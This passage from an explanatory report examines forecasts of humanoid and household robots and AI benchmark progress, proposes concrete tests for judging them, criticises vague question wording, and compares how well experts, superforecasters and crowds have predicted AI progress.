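Morgan Stanley gave no probability, and in 2025 it said it expected adoption to be fairly slow until the mid-2030s. Poor sales in 2030 would therefore not count against its forecast, and by 2050 few people will remember who wrote the report. JPMorgan's forecast will be easier to check. The bank expects US production of 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids by 2030 and possibly 1.5 million by 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). It would also help to know how many of these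 robots are put to work, because a company can build thousands just to collect training data.

The table suggests a test for each of the main forecasts. The forecasters haven't agreed to these tests, and some would surely object.

| Forecast | Date to judge it | It was right if |
|---|---|---|
| Huang: human-level robots | End of 2026 | One robot matches a typical adult on most of 20 everyday physical tasks |
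| Marcus: no competent cook | End of 2029 | No robot has met the Metaculus terms in unfamiliar kitchens |
| Metzger: warehouse robots on sale | End of 2029 | Customers of at least two companies have reordered after a year's use |
| Brooks: no expensive home robot before 2030 | End of 2029 | No robot on sale can reach every room unaided in 90 of 100 randomly chosen homes |
| Brooks: no affordable one before 2035 | End of 2034 | No robot under $10,000 can do the same |
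| Brooks: poor dexterity | January 1, 2036 | No robot in regular commercial use can do ten of 20 common hand tasks at half of human speed |
| Morgan Stanley: nearly a billion humanoids | End of 2050 | Between 500 million and 2 billion are in working order |

### Rewriting the $20,000 robot

The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a machine that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. The forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The earlier figure comes from an archived copy of another Metaculus page.

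The site also lists 14 factors behind the forecast and labels 13 of them as making the robot more likely. One of the 13 is that the resolution criteria are uncertain, so some forecasters apparently expect loose wording to help. Another is that unreliable motors and safety certification delay adoption, which should make the robot less likely, so the list doesn't deserve much weight.

Nearly every part of the headline question could let a weak product count:

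- "Commercially available" could include a robot that only laboratories can buy, or one that customers have paid a deposit for but not received.
- "General-purpose" could describe any robot with two arms, even if it does only three jobs.
- "Capable of" sets no success rate.
- "Learning new tasks via video" could mean that an owner films a task once on a phone. It could also mean that the company trains the robot on thousands of hours of video and sends out an update.
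- "Under $20,000" could leave out the hands or a monthly subscription.

Some humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the price is the easy part. The question mostly depends on what "learning" means, and the headline doesn't define it. A better version would need terms like these:

1. By December 31, 2029, a company has delivered at least 1,000 of the robots to private buyers.
2. The price is under $20,000 in 2026 dollars, including hands, software and three years of any subscription the robot needs.
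3. A tester with no stake in the result buys three robots and chooses ten household tasks without telling the company.
4. An adult films each task in one home, for up to ten minutes. The robot gets the video and 24 hours to learn, and the company adds no other data for that task.
5. The robot attempts each task 30 times in a different home. It gets no remote assistance and can take up to five times as long as the adult.
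6. It passes if it succeeds at least 27 times out of 30 on at least eight of the ten tasks, without injuring anyone.
7. If nobody has published a successful test by June 30, 2030, the answer is no.

Thirty attempts are enough to separate a good robot from a poor one. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would succeed in at least 27 of them about 94% of the time, while one with a true rate of 70% would do so about 1% of the time.

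The last term penalizes a good robot that nobody tests, but it means two judges would give the same answer. Whoever writes the question should also raise the money for the test, which might cost less than $100,000. Forecasters should probably give this version a much lower chance than 74%.

An easy way to check the wording of any milestone is to show a draft to one optimist and one sceptic and ask each to describe a product that would barely pass and one that would barely fail. If they disagree about whether any of the four products passes, the wording is still ambiguous.

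### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is a more systematic source of open forecasts. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters, who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. By spring 2026 it had run a round of questions specifically on robotics.

In 2025, the panel was already forecasting the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would make, a question discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert expected it to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. The milestone is well worded because it is a share of trips, so the answer will be a number.

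Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 and about four million a month by September 2026, roughly six times as many. If the total number of ride-hailing trips hasn't changed, the driverless share is now about 1.7%. It would have to grow by about 80% a year to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and by about 60% a year to reach 12%. Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% in the year to September, and at that rate the share would reach only about 9%. The experts' forecast therefore depends on new cities and new competitors, but it isn't unreasonable.

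Across all questions in the panel's first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

The panel's 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 was a forecast of how panelists would vote, although the institute first reported it as a probability. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress as the best match and 28% would choose slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

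One expert might be certain that 23% of voters will choose rapid progress and that it will lose. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, so the answers don't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

The original wording had spread before the institute corrected its report in November 2025, and in December Wladawsky-Berger repeated the "23% chance" alongside the corrected version.

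Even with the correction, the best match may be a bad one. The slowest of the three descriptions still has AI doing fairly standard work in homes and factories, so a panelist who expects robots to be worse than that in 2030 would have to vote for a description they don't believe.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute improved its question by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median answer in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was 80%. This figure is an actual probability, although it is still about a vote. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work, so neither date is a forecast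 about robots.

### Who forecasts AI well over a year or two

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran one of the first good tests of people who forecast AI progress. In 2021 he commissioned the prediction site Hypermind to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks (standard AI tests) in June of each of the next four years.

The first forecasts were far off. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, and the best program got 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

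Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 on MATH and MMLU and compared them with those of several other groups. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, and both were well calibrated. AI experts from a separate tournament came next, followed by that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind came last. Knowing about AI and knowing about the previous year's miss both seem to have helped. With only two benchmarks, the ranking is weak evidence about which group is best.

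The superforecasters had this problem in more than one year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites a 2025 paper in which both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY.

A later group of 421 people did better. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts they made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and they joined mainly through a newsletter and social media.

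| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
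| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too low on two others. OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open, which helped them somewhat by raising the starting scores to about 72% for software and 24% for mathematics.

The forecasters did much worse outside the benchmarks. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because it started from an outdated figure. Even with the right figure, their usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have given at most $19.2 billion.

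### Why this may not carry over to robots

The forecasters of 2025 could extrapolate from how fast a score had risen. Household robots have hardly any scores like this, because companies choose which tasks their robots do and in which homes. One of the few comparable figures for any kind of robot is the number of driverless taxi rides, which California's regulator publishes.

Small errors also compound over longer forecasts. If someone overestimates the yearly growth factor by 20%, their forecast will be 20% too high after one year and about six times the true value after ten. A ten-year forecast for a robot also depends on manufacturing, safety approval and sales, which benchmark scores don't measure. The misses on revenue and public opinion suggest that people can predict test scores well without being able to predict what happens outside the test.

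The lesson from Steinhardt's first contest, that forecasters should expect faster progress, could make robot forecasts worse. Expecting faster progress would have improved the forecast that researchers surveyed in 2016 made for the Putnam math competition, but worsened their forecast for folding laundry, which was already too optimistic.

A large record of good forecasts doesn't show whether the open robot forecasts are right either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often things happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The forecasts looked hours to years ahead, so most were probably about much nearer events than a robot that can care for elderly people.

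It is also hard to get better at ten-year forecasts through practice. Someone who makes one at 30 and waits for each result before making another will have four results by 70. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and even fewer ten-year forecasts about robots have resolved.

Half of the people in Epoch AI's review expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, apparently including physical work. The other half expected this later. The second group scored slightly better on the forecasts for 2025, but the difference could easily be chance. The groups disagree enormously about what robots will do in the next few years, and a year of benchmark scores gave almost no evidence about which group is right.
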